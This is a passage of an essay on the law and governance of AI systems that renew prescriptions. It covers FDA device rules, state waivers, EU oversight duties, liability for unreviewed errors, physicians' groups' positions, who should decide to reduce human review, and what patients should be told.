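### When software becomes a medical device

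In the United States, the FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exemption. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software must meet all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
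- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that software tell the clinician which expected facts about the patient are missing. It considers software for urgent decisions a medical device because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its output. In one of its examples, a tool that ranks depression treatments but does not identify the studies that best match the patient is also a device, even though a clinician makes the decision.

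The renewal system might qualify for the exemption while it only shows physicians a recommendation and the records behind it. It would probably stop qualifying once it sends approvals to pharmacies by itself. The legal change therefore comes when physicians stop reviewing approvals before release, even if they read every one the next day. Moving later from full retrospective review to a 10% sample does not affect whether the system qualifies. Nolla Health's acne app would probably not qualify at any stage, because it analyses photographs of skin.

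The exemption depends on whether the physician can check the software's output, but nobody has to measure whether she does. If she approves 40 renewals in a row without opening a record, the software's legal status doesn't change. The FDA mentions automation bias as a reason for its interpretation, but a clinic could meet the conditions with reviewers who catch very few errors.

The FDA can authorise a medical device to work autonomously, as it has done with software that screens for diabetic retinopathy. The developer must usually give the FDA evidence first. Later changes may need a new application, but if the FDA has reviewed a predetermined change control plan in advance, the developer can make the changes it covers without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission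 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

A developer might use such a plan to retrain its system on new bottle labels. It probably could not use the plan to remove the physician, because changes must stay within the device's intended use, and advising a physician is a different use from renewing prescriptions without one.

### The FDA's questions about autonomy

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that rates a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A function that acts under a clinician's supervision ranks below one that is fully autonomous. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

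The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. Independent clinicians could, for example, review a sample of real outputs. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this trade and points out that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company. The trade is poor for rare and serious errors, because a sample can easily miss them.

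None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could take months or years, and that FDA's paper leaves open which functions count as devices. Meanwhile, MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation.

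### Federal devices and state prescribers

The FDA regulates devices, while states decide who may practise medicine. A system that renews prescriptions could fall under both, or each authority could leave it to the other. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA declined to comment on Doctronic's pilot and said the issue was outside its purview. Zach Boyd of Utah's AI office said that the state was handling its own side and the FDA would work out the rest.

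Sara Gerke, I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh think it is legally risky to let AI renew prescriptions autonomously under a state waiver. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* summarises their paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. A state waiver does not make a tool lawful under federal law. It is still unclear whether the tool is a device that needs FDA authorisation, and whether software may prescribe at all, since federal drug law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner. Gerke thinks a lawful renewal probably needs a human clinician.

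Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a former FDA chief counsel told Politico the agency might defer to the states or might step in later. Clinics that stop reviewing outputs under a state waiver should keep enough physicians to resume review if the FDA steps in.

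Some states may go beyond waivers. *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, The Insider's Russian summary of Associated Press reporting, describes similar waivers in Texas and Wyoming and plans in Iowa, Idaho and other states to license medical AI services. A licence would strengthen the argument that the software can lawfully prescribe, but a federal court could still disagree.

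### What the European Union requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include most medical devices containing AI, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

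Article 14 doesn't require a human to check every medical output. It does require two people to confirm each match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not write a similar rule for medicine, so a hospital could argue that sampling is enough for low-risk outputs. The argument is much weaker when the harm is irreversible, because the power to reverse an output is then of little use after release.

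These duties do not apply yet. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Explicit consent is one exception, but a patient who consents can still ask for a human to intervene. A wrong renewal could plausibly count as significant, so a European clinic would need a physician on call even if no physician routinely read the approvals.

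### Decisions that only a human may make

Some state laws prohibit leaving certain decisions to AI alone. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, a health insurer may use AI to help assess claims, but only a physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such adverse decisions, even in part.

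Neither law stops an insurer from letting AI approve requests. That fits the earlier argument about refused treatment, since a wrong denial can go unnoticed when the patient gives up. But requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee a careful one. A physician who signs 100 denials an hour has 36 seconds for each. Lawmakers who want careful review would also need to ask insurers for a detection rate, or at least for the time reviewers spend.

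### Who is liable at each stage

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so the following table applies ordinary negligence and product law to each stage. A clinician or organisation is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence as well as its own.

| Stage | Signing clinician | Clinics or hospital | Developer |
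|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Her own decision, as before | Care of patient data | Little, since nobody acts on the output |
| Full pre-release review | Approving an error that a careful physician would catch | Giving reviewers too little time or information | A defective product or missing warnings |
| Full retrospective review | Reviewing late or missing the error | Releasing outputs before review | A defective product or missing warnings |
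| Sampling | Errors in the outputs she reviews | The gate, the sample and the response to warnings | A defective product, and its part in any decision to reduce review |

When clinicians review fewer AI outputs, responsibility for errors in the unreviewed ones should move to the people who decided to reduce review. Otherwise, clinicians answer for outputs they never saw. Clinics should check whose name appears on each prescription, because a physician named on 1,000 renewals a month may have to defend all of them.

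### A harmful renewal that nobody sampled

Suppose the man whose cardiologist halved his lisinopril collects tablets at the old dose, faints on the stairs and breaks his hip. The system had approved the renewal with a score of 99%, and no physician read it because it was not in the 10% sample. The patient would therefore struggle to show that a physician had been careless.

He could argue that the clinics were careless when they stopped full review. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a test for negligence: a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. This is close to the formula for the value of a review. In the earlier levothyroxine example, a review prevents 3 units of harm and costs 1, so clinics that knew those figures and stopped reviewing would struggle to defend the decision. If one renewal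 in 1,000 were wrong instead of one in 100, a review would prevent 0.3 units, and the decision would be much easier to defend. Courts rarely calculate these values, but clinics that never measured their error rate would have little evidence that stopping was reasonable.

His lawyer would probably look for a cheaper precaution than full review, such as an automatic check of the dose against the newest prescription. The lack of such a check might count against the clinics, and it might make the product defective. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law. A new EU directive treats software as a product if it is sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person need not prove that the developer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

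Suppose instead that the cardiologist only told the man to cut his tablets in half, and the only record was in her notes. The clinics might have had a good gate, a low error rate and a sensible sample, and everyone may have acted reasonably. He could then receive no compensation. Sampling leaves this gap because it lets some harmful errors through, as clinics that use it know.

Insurance may not close the gap. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice cover that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. If that means a patient must show that a competent physician would have done better, the man could still lose his claim, because a physician with the same records might have made the same mistake.

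It would be fairer for the organisation that benefits from skipping review to pay for serious harm from unreviewed errors, even without proof of fault. If, hypothetically, one approval in 10,000 led to a hospital admission costing $20,000, this would add an average of $2 to the cost of each renewal. That would matter to a company like Doctronic, which charges $4 per renewal, and would give it a reason to keep reviewing renewals of the drugs most likely to put someone in hospital.

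Any of these claims depends on evidence, so the clinics should record the software version, the information the system used, its score and whether a human saw the output. Without these records, the man may never learn that an AI made the decision.

### What physicians' groups and supporters want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' association, opposes AI prescribing without a physician. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should be, in the AMA's words, "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA also wants regular audits, including after significant changes to a model. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) called for model legislation to prohibit using AI in place of a physician to prescribe and to prohibit licensing AI "providers".

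The best clinical argument for this position is that a renewal gives a physician a chance to notice something else. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash. But this argument, like the Utah board's letter, assumes that a physician reassesses the patient at every renewal.

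The AMA's October framework is more flexible. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, AI should earn clinical authority through evidence, and oversight can change as the evidence does. This is close to a gate, where review can be reduced once the evidence is strong enough. It is hard to reconcile with a rule that AI must never decide alone, and the AMA would help clinics more if it stated how much evidence would be enough to let AI prescribe, say, a hay-fever tablet on its own.

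NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November the AMA sought legal protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI, and liability for vendors, manufacturers or distributors when a defective product harms a patient. The first request is sensible, because a physician who fears a lawsuit for disagreeing has another reason to click "approve". The second could go too far if it excused a reviewer who approved an obvious error. The October framework has a better rule, which assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A physician with 30 seconds per renewal has little ability to prevent harm, far less than the clinic that set her quota.

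Supporters of autonomous prescribing mostly argue that it would improve access and lower costs. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, told Politico that automating routine renewals could lower costs and leave clinicians more time for complex cases. Someone with no physician may otherwise get no medicine at all. Gerke and her co-authors reply that people also stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or complicated instructions, which automated renewal does not solve.

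Some supporters claim much more. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but Utah's published results measure the AI's agreement with the company's physicians, so they can't support his claim. An August article in JAMA, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, predicts that AI alone will probably outperform physicians working with AI in the thinking parts of medicine. The dermatology experiment described earlier is consistent with this prediction, though it used exam questions. The JAMA article's authors include the chief executive of a health-AI company and a venture capitalist. The AMA has interests too, since its members stand to lose work and want less legal risk.

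### Who should hold the gate

The developer is a poor choice to decide when review may be reduced. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, so at three minutes of review each, it would take in $80 an hour to cover the physician and all other expenses. American physicians generally cost more than that, so the company probably loses money on each renewal until it reduces review. It also employs the reviewers and holds the data. It could decide which cases to count, whether to accept second opinions and when to stop, and each choice could look reasonable alone.

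The reply is that nobody knows the system better than its developer, who can see every version and every failed request. An outsider may not know what to look for. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports a related argument from healthcare provider groups, who want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

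The developer knows its system best, which is a good reason to make it produce the evidence but a weak reason to let it judge the result. Drug companies also know their drugs best, and they run the trials, but the FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale.

A state licensing board has clinical knowledge and a duty to the public. However, most of its members are physicians, whose profession loses work when review ends, and the board may have no statistician. By contrast, The Insider reports that a council of five AI specialists, none of them a physician, oversees Doctronic's pilot. Such a council may understand confidence intervals but miss a clinical risk, such as bleeding from ticagrelor.

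A hospital committee knows its own patients and can stop a system within the hour. But the hospital saves money when it reviews fewer outputs, and small hospitals may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. An online renewal service may not involve a hospital.

An outside evaluator can recheck cases without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that those who judge test results be independent of both the company seeking authorisation and the model's developer. If a developer can choose and pay its evaluator, it can look for a lenient one. A state could instead appoint the evaluator and charge the company a fee. Rechecking 200 random approvals at three minutes each takes ten hours, so the work need not be expensive.

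The best arrangement is probably for the developer to supply the data, an appointed evaluator to check them, and a public body with both clinicians and statisticians to decide whether to reduce review. Within a hospital, a committee could make that decision if the managers whose budgets benefit have no vote. Restoring full review should be much easier than reducing it, so the developer, the evaluator, the hospital and the public body should each be able to restore it without the others' agreement.

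### What to tell the patient

A patient who agrees to use the service while a physician checks every renewal has not agreed to go without that check. The clinics should ask for consent again when pre-release review ends. "Physicians oversee this service" would still be true if physicians reviewed a 10% sample, but most people would take it to mean that a physician had looked at their own prescription.

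A short notice could be much clearer:

> An AI system will decide on this renewal. No clinician will check it before it goes to the pharmacy, though a physician reviews about one in ten renewals afterwards. The system cannot see your doctors' notes, so please check the strength on the label against your latest instructions. You can ask for a physician to decide instead.

The notice might also have prevented the man's fall, because he knew that his dose had changed and the system did not.

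Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. The duty does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

Consent also needs a realistic alternative. If a physician's review would take four days and the patient has two tablets left, the patient will accept the AI whatever the notice says. Where the law and the drug allow it, the clinics could offer a few days' supply to cover the wait. In the British study of autonomous skin checks, 86% of patients agreed to a decision by AI alone, so a clinic that offers a real choice should plan for perhaps one patient in seven to ask for a human.

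A patient who agrees to an unchecked renewal should keep the right to compensation. He can decide whether he is comfortable with an AI, but he can't inspect its error rate or choose the sample size. If a later review finds that his renewal was wrong, the clinics should tell him what happened and whether a person or the AI made the decision, even if he came to no harm.
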